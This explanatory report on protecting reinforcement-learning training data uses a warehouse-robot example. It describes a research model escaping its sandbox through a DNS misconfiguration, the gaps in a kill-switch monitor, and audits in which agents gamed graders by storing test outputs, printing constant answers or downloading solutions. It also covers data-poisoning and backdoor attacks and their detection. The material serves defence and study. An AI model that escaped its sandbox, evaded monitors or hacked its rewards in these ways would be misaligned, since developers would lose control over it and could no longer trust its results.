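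Outside evaluators need more access than other suppliers because they have to find problems the developer missed. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. The evaluators can see model checkpoints, source code and training data, but only as far as each evaluation requires, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### OpenAI's restrictions in November 2026

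OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company now restricts its most capable models. Training runs have no live internet access. The models work in sandboxes with limited privileges, inside virtual machines, with further barriers around the network and cloud systems. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before public release.

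These rules followed an escape from an earlier set of rules. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new network controls designed so that breaking into one program or service wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also removed some shared services and reduced standing privileges, permissions an account holds all the time instead of only when it needs them.

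On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. According to OpenAI, the model exploited an error in the settings for DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and reached another company's chatbot. Monitors detected the escape, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

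When training resumed, OpenAI replaced the live web with a large indexed collection of stored pages. A model can still practise searching and reading, but it can't attack the websites. Stored pages also help data security because the company can check and hash them once and know that nobody has changed them between runs. However, a page already poisoned when OpenAI copied it would stay poisoned.

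#### The Control Room

OpenAI also built the Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to a model (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Each job gets an ID when it starts. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with the Control Room whether that ID is still authorized. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends the job's ID to the Control Room, which then refuses all further requests from that job. If the Control Room itself fails, every job loses access.

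OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models because researchers change their training code too often for safety controls there to be reliable. The warehouse firm could likewise check permissions at the data store, where a researcher's script can't bypass the check.

Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds, because the system briefly stores earlier authorizations to handle the number of requests. A gigabit connection can carry 4.4 GB in that time, more than half the warehouse dataset. The Control Room also stops only the model's output, so it wouldn't necessarily interrupt a copying command the agent had already started. For small datasets, blocking the outgoing connection in advance matters more than stopping the agent quickly.

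#### When employees start using the model

The internet ban applies to training. OpenAI says that once a model passes the review for staff use, employees can give it access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Ordinary permissions then matter more. In one internal test, OpenAI found that an agent connected without good reason to other machines under its owner's account but failed to get into other employees' machines.

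EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't claim its sandboxes are impossible to breach. The company hasn't published the number of escape attempts before and after the changes, so how much the changes helped is hard to tell. The September escape suggests that sandboxes need to be backed up by monitoring. Monitoring caught that escape, but OpenAI's account wouldn't include any that triggered no alert.

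### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covered, though this varied widely between jobs. It said the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no amount. A significant number of jobs involving its Astra models were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems. One of Reuters' sources said OpenAI had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security that month.

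Those costs come from a company whose models can find unknown flaws in its sandboxes. The warehouse firm's robots can't do that, so the firm doesn't need to monitor its agent's reasoning or keep a team of AI attackers. Most of its expense would be the engineering time to set up perhaps 20 accounts and keep their permissions up to date.

#### Slower debugging and failed jobs

A researcher who used to open the buffer directly now has to file a request, and some tools may stop working. Until August 2026, firms that ran Ray on Kubernetes couldn't use its login together with its History Server, a tool for looking at past jobs. Anyscale explains that with the login on, the server couldn't retrieve job history and some other requests failed. A team investigating a crashed training run would have had good reason to turn the login off.

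Authentication also creates new ways for a job to fail. According to Ray's documentation, from version 2.61 a machine with a wrong or missing token can't join a cluster that requires one, and a machine with authentication on can't join a cluster with it off. Refusing the connection is safer than turning authentication off without warning, but one machine that someone forgot to configure can delay a training run.

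Expiring credentials are riskier for long runs. Suppose a two-week run uses 100 programs, each of which renews its token every hour. That makes 33,600 renewals. If one renewal in 10,000 fails, the chance that at least one fails during the run is

$$1 - 0.9999^{33{,}600} \approx 97\%.$$

If a single failure to renew a token stops the run, the run will almost certainly stop. Renewing each token ten minutes early, and retrying if that fails, prevents a brief fault from doing harm. The problem occurs in real software. Safety CLI, which republishes Ray's release notes, lists a fix for token expiry in the part of Ray that adds and removes machines. But there seem to be no published measurements of how often expired credentials stop training jobs, and the failure rate assumed here is invented.

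#### Less sharing

An OpenAI security engineer who posts anonymously on X says that thousands of the company's researchers build, change and test training environments that need many different tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety gain would justify this for a company acting alone. OpenAI's policy is less drastic, cutting off only the models during training.

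Tight access controls also limit what outside evaluators can find. An evaluator who sees only the records needed for a planned test may miss poisoned records that nobody thought to test for. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the November agreements fall short of that. Evaluators from Apollo Research, one of the four groups, can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently.

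## What should recurring checks of the data examine, and how often?

Permissions limit who can change the data, and recurring checks show whether somebody changed the data anyway or whether they were already bad when they arrived. An integrity check tests whether the records are the ones the firm approved. An access check covers who has read or written the records, and who could. A content check examines the records themselves for problems such as rewards that don't match what happened. The firm needs all three, because a dataset poisoned before anyone signed it passes the integrity check, and a content check can't detect that an employee copied the whole buffer.

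### Integrity checks before each run

Before a run starts, the learner verifies the dataset's signature, compares its version number with the highest it has accepted, and recalculates the hash. At 2 GB/s, hashing the warehouse's 7 GB takes 3.5 seconds, so the firm can repeat these checks before every run and every restart from a checkpoint. The checks should also cover the grader and the buffer library, which are much smaller.

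Under the NSA's 2025 guidance, a firm should abort the run and audit the whole database if a certificate check fails. Some failures will be false alarms, because an expired certificate also fails the check. Aborting before training begins wastes little work, but with a live buffer the check may fail two weeks into a run, when aborting would waste more. The firm could then stop the learner, have the robots record to a separate store, and return to the last checkpoint saved while the buffer still passed the check.

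#### Provenance records

A provenance record logs where each piece of data came from and who changed it. For language-model data, Li and colleagues want the record to include the program that generated each sample, the filter that selected it, and the version of the checker that scored it. The warehouse firm would record the robot, the time, the grader version, the policy version that chose the action, and the name of anyone who later corrected the data.

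Suppose the firm learns that somebody controlled one of its robots for two hours on Tuesday. At one transition a second, that robot wrote 7,200 records. The firm can use the log to find those records and every checkpoint and policy that used them. Without the log, it would have to discard the whole buffer.

The usual remedy is to retrain without the bad records, but unlearning may take less computation. *TrajDeleter* (2024) describes a way to make a trained agent forget chosen trajectories. In one test, poisoning 5% of a dataset lowered agents' performance by 7% to 37% on three tasks, and unlearning restored it to the level of agents retrained on clean data. That poison only lowered performance, and a firm removing a backdoor would find it harder to tell whether unlearning had worked. For both retraining and unlearning, the firm needs the provenance record to know which trajectories to remove.

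### Access checks

The access logs show which accounts read data and how much. With the 1,000-record limit, several hundred requests from a researcher's account in one night are reason to call the researcher. The learner's account is harder to judge because it reads all day. But the learner draws records at random and often repeats them, while a thief copying the buffer would probably read each record once, in order.

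The firm should also list the permissions that nobody has used for, say, 90 days, and remove them. This limits what an intruder can do with a stolen account, and an engineer who still needs a permission can ask for it back.

Finally, the firm should scan its own addresses from outside its network to see which services are reachable. The owners of the exposed Ray servers could have found them this way. A daily scan is worthwhile because one changed setting can expose a service.

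An intruder who controls the buffer's server can read its memory without making a request, so the logs won't show it, and may also be able to delete log entries. The server should therefore send its logs to a separate machine where it can add entries but not change or delete them.

### Content checks that a program can run on every record

*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) tests a training method against four kinds of corrupted data. A warehouse could look for each of them automatically.

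| Corruption | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Positive rewards turned negative | Run the approved grader again and compare the results |
| Random errors added to the states | Compare a stationary robot's readings with its normal sensor noise |
| Next states shuffled | Check that the robot could have travelled that far in one step |
| Actions altered | Check that the robot moved as the recorded action would have moved it |

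Rerunning the grader is the most useful of these checks. The false rewards in the Atari backdoor attacks would have passed a range check, but they didn't match the game's own scoring. A program can compare all one million rewards, so the firm doesn't need a sample.

Checking a stored reward by recomputing it requires the grader version that produced the original. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends storing that version number with the agent's full output and each component of the reward. The grader must also give the same answer every time it scores the same work. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on language models from Xiaomi, rejects a language-model judge for its cybersecurity tasks because the judge's verdicts on the same work varied between runs.

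An attacker can pass all four checks by recording something that really happened. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that learns robot movements from demonstrations. The attack replaced five of 500 demonstrations with ones the researchers had carried out in the simulator and replayed to confirm that they worked. Every movement was physically possible. The Daze simulator attack might be easier to catch, because the simulator carries out random actions instead of the ones the agent chose.

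### The Avalon-M1 audits

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe their recurring checks in unusual detail. They trained a 120-billion-parameter language model in 147 environments to work in teams of up to nine agents. Every one to three days, they audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions.

For each session, they extracted one record containing every tool result, reward and error, and the reason the session ended. They then ran four kinds of check:

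- Rules that should hold throughout the run. They looked for sessions that had ended twice, results accepted after the end, and rewards that weren't finite numbers.
- Health rates, meaning how many sessions were lost to technical failures.
- Known patterns of cheating, such as commands that read the grader's files or downloaded code from a hosting site.
- Scores. Many sessions with exactly the same score usually meant that a constant answer was earning it. They also rebuilt the work from the three best sessions in each environment and tested what it really did.

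They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it. These were some of the problems they found:

| Problem | Environments affected |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed answers or hidden tests | 60 |
| Technical failures ended sessions | 49 |
| A constant answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| The agents' program passed the work to an existing tool | 15 |
| Agents could find the solution in files, code history or online | 14 |
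| The reward favoured the wrong behaviour | 11 |
| Language-model graders failed | 11 |
| The agents' program looked up stored answers | 2 |

In one environment, agents had to write a C compiler. One agent ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the results in a table. It scored 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. In another environment, agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. Printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score.

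#### What the team changed

Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments and changed the sandbox and other shared software. Feedback now includes only correctness, scores and counts. After they rewrote the compiler's test programs more thoroughly, the stored table failed on 98.6% of them, up from none.

Fixing one leak often led agents to another. Some agents had found solutions in the later history of a software project. After the team removed that history, an audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded the solution from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. A single audit before training would have missed these downloads, because the agents only changed their method after the fix.

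Some checks also ran during the sessions. The agents had almost full control of their sandbox, so a server outside it compared the important files with a list made at the start. Agents could fake the time a file was last modified, but not a second timestamp that the system updates whenever a file changes. The server repeated the comparison after grading, before giving any credit. An agent could still have defeated this check by replacing several of the sandbox's tools at once, but the team hadn't seen this happen.

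These audits looked for faulty rewards, not outside attackers. They might well catch someone who tampered with a grader, since the scores would change, but they would be much less likely to catch a backdoor that affected one session in 4,000 and left its score looking normal.

#### Similar audits elsewhere

Xiaomi's team had one agent search the training environments for ways to cheat, and kept fixing them until it found no more. The models still cheated during training. Confirmed cases stayed below 2% of trajectories, but in a batch of about 25,000 trajectories, even 1% would be 250. The grader set the rewards of confirmed cheats to zero before the model learned from them. An audit every few days would be too late to do that.

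*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a smaller language model, describes an audit of 4,352 trajectories that confirmed four cases of cheating, all on the same task. Grouping the findings by task would have shown which task was faulty.

### How many records somebody has to read

A program can't recognize every kind of poison, so people may have to look at some records. If a fraction $p$ of the records is poisoned, the chance that $n$ random records include none of them is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of including at least one,

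$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The smallest share altered in the original Atari backdoor attack was 0.025%, which gives $n \approx 12{,}000$. This assumes that reviewers recognize every poisoned record they see. If they spot only one in ten, the effective share falls to 0.0025% and $n$ rises to about 120,000. At ten seconds per record, the review would take 333 hours, or about two months of full-time work.

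Poisoned samples can be harder to find in a larger dataset. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), a study of language models trained with automatically checked rewards, found that 200 poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the dataset's size. A reviewer needs to draw about 300 samples from a dataset of 20,000 to be reasonably sure of including one of those 200, or about 15,000 from a dataset of a million. The NSA proposes adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples, but this finding suggests that doing so won't remove a backdoor whose trigger never appears in clean data.

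If the dataset is small, the firm should check all of it. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, trained a robot on 320 clean demonstrations and three poisoned ones. When a trigger word appeared in its instructions, the robot froze and never completed the task. A reviewer would have to watch 204 of the 323 demonstrations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned one, so watching the rest isn't much more work.

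Random samples are better for measuring common faults than for finding rare sabotage. To find sabotage, reviewers should start where it is most likely, such as in data from a new supplier, edited records and trajectories with exceptionally high scores.

### Why honest data set off alarms

The NSA recommends running anomaly detection before training to find records that look unlike the rest. Its guidance also offers a rule of thumb that gradual change in the data is more likely to be drift, which is natural change over time, while abrupt change is more likely to be an attack.

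That rule works poorly for reinforcement learning, because exploration and policy updates also shift untampered data, sometimes abruptly. A robot that discovers a shortcut may start sending pictures of a different aisle within an hour. But a backdoor attack that alters 0.025% of the records barely changes any average.

The data may also mix records from several policies. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when data collection continues during training, some trajectories come from an older policy than the one being updated. A fairer test compares each record with others from the same policy version, which is one reason to log that version.

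Even a good detector produces many false alarms when poisoned records are rare. Suppose it catches all 250 poisoned records in the warehouse's million but also flags 5% of the clean ones. That makes about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one in 200 flagged records is poisoned.

If the firm deletes every flagged record without reading it, it may lose honest but unusual records, such as collisions and near misses, that the robot particularly needs to learn from. Li and colleagues warn that over-cleaned records of agents' work lose the failures and retries that show which actions mattered. Keeping only high-scoring trajectories is also risky because, as *Occamy-1.0* points out, the filter may select trajectories that scored well by cheating.

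### How well tested filters work

*BAFFLE* (2022), which introduced the offline attack of that name, tested two filters designed for image classifiers. Both examine the activity inside a network trained on the suspect data. Activation clustering splits the records into two groups by activity and treats a small group as poisoned. The spectral method removes a fixed number of records with the most unusual activity. Attackers had poisoned 10% of the training data. The table averages the results over agents trained with nine algorithms.

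| Robot | Clustering: poisoned records found | Clustering: flagged records that were poisoned | Spectral: poisoned records found | Spectral: flagged records that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 17% | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| HalfCheetah | 13% | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 36% | 19% | 31% | 19% |

If 10% of the test records were also poisoned, each filter's flags on Hopper were correct about as often as random flags would have been. The spectral method also had an advantage, because the researchers set its limit using the true number of poisoned records, which a real defender would not know.

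Clustering did better on a driving task with a white patch as the trigger, finding half of the poisoned records on average. It found all of them with an agent trained by CQL and none with one trained by BCQ, although both agents had learned from the same poisoned dataset. The firm therefore can't know in advance how many poisoned records clustering will find.

Kiourti and colleagues found that clustering also failed on their Atari agent, even when 10% of the test images contained the trigger. The agent chose the target action for more than one legitimate reason, so the clean records already formed two groups, and the poisoned records were grouped with one of them. Clustering into three groups separated the poisoned records, but a defender wouldn't know to use three.

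Checks that look for unusual records can miss poisoned ones that look too normal. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, using data for ordinary fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. When the filter wrongly flagged 5% of clean examples, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned ones in one dataset and none in two others, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. Flagging unusually predictable text would have worked much better on two of the three datasets, but the defender would have had to guess that the poisoned text differed in that direction.

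*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used the movements of nearby cars as the backdoor's trigger. Smoothing the recorded trajectories before training gave some protection against backdoors that made the car brake suddenly, but less against those that made it turn. Training with DP-SGD, which limits how much any one record can change the network, didn't prevent the crashes.

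*COPA* (2022) instead trains many policies on separate parts of the dataset and combines their decisions, so that a few bad trajectories can't change the result. Its guarantee held when at most about 0.02% of trajectories were poisoned for one Atari game and 0.01% for another. Both are below the 0.025% in the Atari attack, though that figure counts single states rather than trajectories.

Developers can at least use past cases to improve filters for cheating. *SearchArt* (2026), which trained an agent to search the web, updated its automatic auditor after each experiment. An updated auditor had to catch at least 95% of the cheats in a test set and flag fewer than 5% of the normal trajectories. It also had to still handle cases that earlier versions had handled. Otherwise the team went back to the previous version. These thresholds apply to known or invented cheats, so the auditor may do worse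 on new ones.

### How often to check

If a change happens at a random moment and the firm checks every $T$ days, the delay before the next check is anywhere from 0 to $T$, with an average of $T/2$. A weekly check that never misses finds a change after three and a half days on average. If each check has only an independent chance $q$ of noticing, the average delay is

$$\frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right).$$

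With $q = 0.5$, the weekly check takes ten and a half days.

A replay buffer may overwrite a false record before the next check. The warehouse's ten robots refill their buffer in about 28 hours, so a weekly check has only a one-in-six chance of finding a particular false record, even if it examines the whole buffer. By the time the record disappears, training has probably used it many times. The firm should check records as they arrive, or keep a separate log that lasts longer than the interval between checks.

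Attackers may also time their attacks. The NSA gives the example of Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its data twice a month at known times. An attacker could make false edits just before a copy, so that it includes them before editors notice. By one estimate, an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Checking the data at random times helps and has little downside. If the firm checks at midnight every day, an attacker who changes the data at 12:01 a.m. has nearly 24 hours before the next check. If the firm instead checks at a random time each day, the average delay between a change made at a random time and the next check rises from 12 hours to 14. But an attacker who can't see when the checks happen can't raise the average delay above 15 hours by choosing when to act.

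#### Checks triggered by events

Many changes come with a warning, so the firm can check at once instead of waiting for the next scheduled check. It should check the data's integrity whenever a run starts or restarts and whenever a supplier delivers a dataset. When it adopts a new grader or buffer library, it should check the content of records made before and after the change. It should check access when a password leaks, an employee leaves or someone publishes a new flaw in Ray. If the firm waited for its quarterly review after such a warning, an intruder would have an average of six weeks before the check.

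A sudden rise in reward should also trigger a check, even though it looks like an improvement. *What Broke & Why* points out that reward goes up when an agent cheats, so the reward alone can't reveal the problem. The warehouse could compare the robots' rewards with a separate count of boxes that customers actually received.

Scheduled checks are still necessary for changes that give no warning, such as an employee copying a few images every day. The NSA says the right interval depends on the system. Avalon-M1's interval of one to three days suited agents that kept finding new ways to cheat. A fixed dataset that nobody has touched needs a hash check before each run, but there is little reason to reread its contents every week.

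Once a check finds a problem, the firm needs to know when the problem began so that it can choose a clean checkpoint. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that comparing only the start and end of training can lead people to mistake the moment a shortcut became obvious for the moment it first appeared. It is better to find a period that contains the change and repeatedly narrow it. If the behaviour persists once it has started, ten comparisons are enough to search about 1,000 checkpoints. This method worked in three of the study's four cases, mostly with shortcuts that left visible traces in the text. Subtler shortcuts may need human reviewers.

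### Computing costs, false alarms and the audit logs

Hashing the data and checking it against simple rules cost almost nothing, but having a language model read trajectories costs much more, as OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring suggests. *What Broke & Why* suggests keeping full logs of evaluations and, if there are too many training runs to store, logs of only a sample of them. Sampling saves money, but the firm may have no record of a session it later needs to investigate.

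False alarms can waste time and damage training. If a check wrongly gives an honest session a reward of zero, the agent learns from that zero as if it were real. Zarov and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement before blocking anything, and recommend treating most warnings during a session as information for a person to review.

Auditing also creates a new collection of sensitive data, because an audit record may contain everything an agent saw and did, copied out of protected storage. The warehouse's audit log would hold pictures of its shelves, and a hospital's could hold treatment records. The auditor's account may be able to read more data than any other, so attackers would have more reason to steal it.

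The audit's findings and the auditor's instructions are also sensitive. An intruder could use a list of unfixed leaks to decide where to look. The instructions describe what the auditor can recognize, so an agent that could read them during training might learn to cheat in ways they don't cover. The agent should therefore have no more access to the instructions than it has to the grader.

The firm can reduce the risk by storing record numbers and hashes in the audit log instead of copies of the images, and retrieving an image only when somebody needs it. If it must keep copies, it can encrypt each month's copies with a separate key and destroy the key after, say, a year. That limits what a thief can take, but a backdoor discovered after 18 months would be harder to trace. The hashes and provenance records contain no images, so the firm can keep them for as long as it uses any policy trained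 on the data.

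## Can a trained agent show that its data were stolen or altered?

The warehouse firm's hashes and logs cover only the copies it holds. If a former employee takes the 7 GB of records to a competitor, the competitor's robots may be the only evidence the firm can examine. Similarly, a firm that buys a trained policy usually can't inspect the training data, so it has to look for a backdoor in the policy itself.

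### ORL-Auditor: rewards as a fingerprint

An owner who uses membership inference to trace stolen data already has the stolen records, but also needs similar records that the suspect policy definitely didn't learn from. In *ORL-AUDITOR*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2024) split each dataset in half and used one half as the outside records for policies trained on the other. An attack classifier of the kind Gomrokchi and colleagues used was right only 45–48% of the time, no better than guessing. Both halves came from the same data-collecting policy, so the result supports the suspicion that Gomrokchi and colleagues' attack partly detected which policy had collected the data.

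ORL-Auditor instead tests whether a suspect policy behaves like policies known to have learned from the dataset. The auditor must be able to send states to the suspect policy and see its actions, but doesn't need its weights. The warehouse firm would proceed as follows.

1. It trains a critic, which estimates future reward as DQN's network does, on the dataset.
2. It trains 15 shadow policies on the dataset, with different random starting points.
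3. It takes one recorded trajectory, shows its states to the suspect and to every shadow policy, and notes the actions they choose.
4. It has the critic score each action, which gives every policy a sequence of expected rewards.
5. It averages the shadow policies' sequences and measures how far each policy's sequence, including the suspect's, is from that average.
6. It tests whether the suspect's distance is an outlier. If so, the firm clears the suspect for that trajectory. If not, it concludes that the suspect learned from it.

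The last step uses Grubbs' test, a standard check for a single outlier. It calculates

$$G = \frac{|d_s - \mu|}{\sigma},$$

where $d_s$ is the suspect's distance, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all 16 distances. At a significance level of 1%, the firm clears the suspect if $G$ exceeds about 2.75. Suppose the shadow distances average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the suspect's distance is 0.20. Including the suspect raises the mean to 0.106 and the standard deviation to 0.0316, so $G$ is about 2.97 and the suspect is in the clear.

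The test starts by assuming that the suspect learned from the data, so a significance level of 1% limits the chance of clearing a policy that did, not the chance of a false accusation. At a level of 0.1%, the threshold rises to about 3.05, and the same suspect is no longer cleared on the same evidence. The lower level therefore leads to more false accusations, although Du and colleagues present it as a more confident judgment. For one algorithm on a walking task, the share of innocent policies that the test cleared fell by more than 10% at the lower level.

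#### How accurate it is

Du and colleagues tried four algorithms on three simulated tasks. For each combination they had five datasets, and tested each dataset against 15 policies trained on it and 120 trained on the others. With the distance measure that did best overall, the test correctly flagged 95% or more of the trajectories in every combination. It wrongly flagged less than 5% in eleven combinations and 11.7% in the twelfth, in which the policies had learned their task badly. (The abstract gives a false positive rate below 2.88%, which doesn't match the results table.)

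The test also worked on public datasets from Google and DeepMind for the HalfCheetah robot, with no false accusations under the same distance measure. But these datasets were easy to tell apart, since policies that copied them scored anywhere from −428 to 12,621.

Du and colleagues did not test a harder case, an innocent policy trained on separate data from the same source, because each data-collecting policy produced only one dataset. Suppose two warehouse operators buy the same robots, with the same factory-installed policy, and each records its own data. The failed membership test suggests that policies trained on the two datasets could behave very similarly, in which case ORL-Auditor might wrongly flag each operator's policy as trained on data stolen from the other.

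#### How a thief could disguise the policy

One way to disguise the theft is to split the stolen data into five parts and train a policy on each. When the auditor sends a state from the dataset, the thief answers using only the policies that weren't trained on it. This barely affected the test on the original three tasks, because all five policies still learned the general character of the dataset. On HalfCheetah, however, detection fell to 87–93% for three algorithms and to 52% for the fourth, TD3PlusBC. Du and colleagues write that the rates consistently stay above 80%, which overlooks the TD3PlusBC result.

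A thief can also add random noise to the actions. On a scale from −1 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 made little difference. Noise of 0.1 hid many of the stolen policies, but it reduced the performance of some by up to 25%. A competitor that had paid nothing for the data might accept that loss.

### Questions that a language model has practised on

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a language model's answers, so the valuable data may be just the questions. The model writes its own answers, so it has no fixed text to memorize. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests for memorized text mostly did little better than guessing.

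One test compares the released model with its version from before reinforcement learning. For each question, the auditor samples eight answers from both versions, then measures how much the success rate changed and how far the word probabilities moved. A classifier combines these measurements. In the main experiments, the classifier had learned from examples of questions that were and weren't in the training data, which a real auditor might not have. The auditor also needs the model's word probabilities, the earlier version and a program that checks the answers. Getting these is feasible for a model with public weights, but much less so for one that a company offers only through its website.

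On competition maths, the test scored a random training question higher than a random question from outside the training data 71–84% of the time. When the auditor allowed only 0.1% false alarms, the test found 7–15% of the training questions. With only 508 questions in total, that limit allowed no false alarms.

#### Why some questions leave little trace

GRPO, one of the two training algorithms tested, generates several answers to each question and gives answer $i$ the weight

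$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. If two of four answers are right, the weights are +1 for the right ones and −1 for the wrong ones, and the model learns to prefer the right ones. If all four are right, every reward equals the mean and every weight is zero. The same happens if all four are wrong. The question was in the training data, but it taught the model almost nothing. DAPO, the other algorithm, discards such questions from the batch.

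The table shows how often a question from the training data scored higher than one from outside it, for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50%.

| Questions | GRPO, 3B | GRPO, 7B | DAPO, 3B | DAPO, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, before and after training | 55% | 53% | 52% | 49% |
| Always wrong, before and after training | 69% | 66% | 56% | 53% |
| All others | 77% | 88% | 91% | 94% |

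The 7-billion-parameter model had already mastered more than a third of the questions, so an auditor could learn almost nothing about them. The trace also takes time to appear. Early in training, the test did no better than guessing, and the full runs went through the questions 60 times.

Most false alarms came from easy questions that the model usually answered correctly before training and even more reliably afterwards. Training on different maths questions could produce the same improvement. The classifier also transferred poorly between GRPO and DAPO, so an auditor who doesn't know the developer's algorithm may get misleading results. Rewriting the answers with another language model weakened the test considerably, but this defence doesn't help a developer whose weights the auditor can examine.

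### Behavioural canaries

An owner who expects misuse can prepare the data in advance. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, consider AI companies that promise not to train on documents their customers upload. An auditor uploads documents containing a rare marker and arranges for some answers to contain an odd pattern, such as a string of emojis or a made-up signature. The auditor rates answers with the pattern more highly, but only when the marker is present. If the company trains on these records with the documents included, the model becomes slightly more likely to produce the pattern when the marker is present, which is in effect a harmless backdoor.

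The auditor doesn't need the weights, but does need the probabilities the model assigns to words, which some companies provide and others don't. The test takes documents that weren't used in training and calculates how much the marker changes the log-probability of the pattern $m$:

$$s = \text{average of}\ \big[\log p(m \mid \text{with marker}) - \log p(m \mid \text{without marker})\big].$$

On a question-answering dataset, $s$ was about 0.08 for models trained on the documents, so the pattern was only about 8% more likely. The reward model learned a strong preference for the pattern, but training transferred only 17–23% of that preference to the final policy.

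Chen and colleagues trained 50 models that followed the rule and 50 that broke it for each of two datasets. At a 10% false positive rate, the test caught 67% of the rule-breakers on one dataset and 60% on the other. These figures are imprecise, with an uncertainty range of 33–77% for the first. A conventional canary, a random string hidden in the documents, did barely better than guessing.

The planted records made up 1% of the training data, and the signal collapsed when their share fell below 0.1%. In a dataset of 31,000 records, 1% is 310, which a determined auditor could plant. But those records have to pass the company's filtering, and the auditor can't see how many do.

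With equal numbers of honest and dishonest companies, 87% of positive results on the first dataset would be correct. If only one company in 20 breaks the rule, that falls to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.67}{0.05 \times 0.67 + 0.95 \times 0.10} \approx 26\%.$$

Chen and colleagues call their result statistical evidence of influence, not definitive proof that anyone misused a particular document.

### Would a court accept it?

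The same arithmetic applies to the warehouse. Suppose a test flags 98% of policies trained on stolen data and 2% of others, roughly what ORL-Auditor achieved in most combinations. If the firm suspects a competitor only because the competitor's robots are good, the chance of theft might be 1% before the test. A positive result raises it to 33%, which is enough to justify investigating but not to satisfy a court that requires theft to be more likely than not. If access logs show that an employee copied the dataset and then joined the competitor, the chance might already be 50%, and a positive result raises it to 98%.

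Testing more trajectories from one suspect helps less than it seems to, because every test relies on the same critic and shadow policies. Even fifty positive results may all be wrong for the same reason. Testing more suspects raises the chance of a false accusation. With ten innocent competitors and a 2% error rate, the chance of accusing at least one is 18%.

The 2% false-positive rate also has to hold for policies trained on similar data from another source. A competitor would say that its robots learned from its own records of a similar warehouse, and the firm can't rebut that with its shadow policies because they all learned from the allegedly stolen data. The firm would need to train a second set of reference policies on separately collected data from similar robots and measure how often the test wrongly flags them. If it has two warehouses, it can try this before accusing anyone.

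In *SoK*, a survey of methods for auditing dataset copyright, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that researchers mostly report accuracy. They recommend formal guarantees, which they call critical in legal contexts. A planted marker could come closer to providing one. If the firm picks one marker at random from 1,000 and keeps it secret, a policy that never learned from the data has a one in 1,000 chance of reacting most strongly to that marker. The firm can calculate this chance without any reference policies. However, a signal as weak as the one in the canary experiments might not stand out among 1,000 markers. The firm also has to plant the marker before the theft and train its own robots from a clean copy so that they don't learn it.

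In most cases, a positive result would help the firm justify an investigation. The firm could ask the competitor for provenance records, which would be much better evidence of where the data came from.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished policy

A buyer who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger and can't try every possible pattern. But the attacker's false rewards trained the agent to predict a high total reward whenever the trigger appears. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses this to narrow the search, looking for a pattern that raises the predicted reward as much as possible when added to the agent's observations. It penalizes large or scattered patterns because attackers usually prefer small, solid patches.

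BIRD then runs the agent in a clean environment with and without the pattern and compares the real rewards:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{score with pattern} - \text{score without pattern}}{\text{largest possible difference in score}}.$$

It reports a backdoor if $\phi$ is −0.9 or lower. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, so an agent whose score falls from 20 to −19 has a $\phi$ of −39/42, or −0.93. The pattern should raise a clean agent's score or make little difference to it.

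BIRD repairs the policy by training it a little further with the recovered pattern present and the true rewards. The recovered pattern is rarely an exact copy of the trigger, so this training alone can leave the real backdoor working. BIRD therefore also resets some of the network's neurons, on the theory that the recovered pattern and the trigger activate many of the same ones. Chen and colleagues tested BIRD against three kinds of attack in ten environments and report nearly perfect detection.

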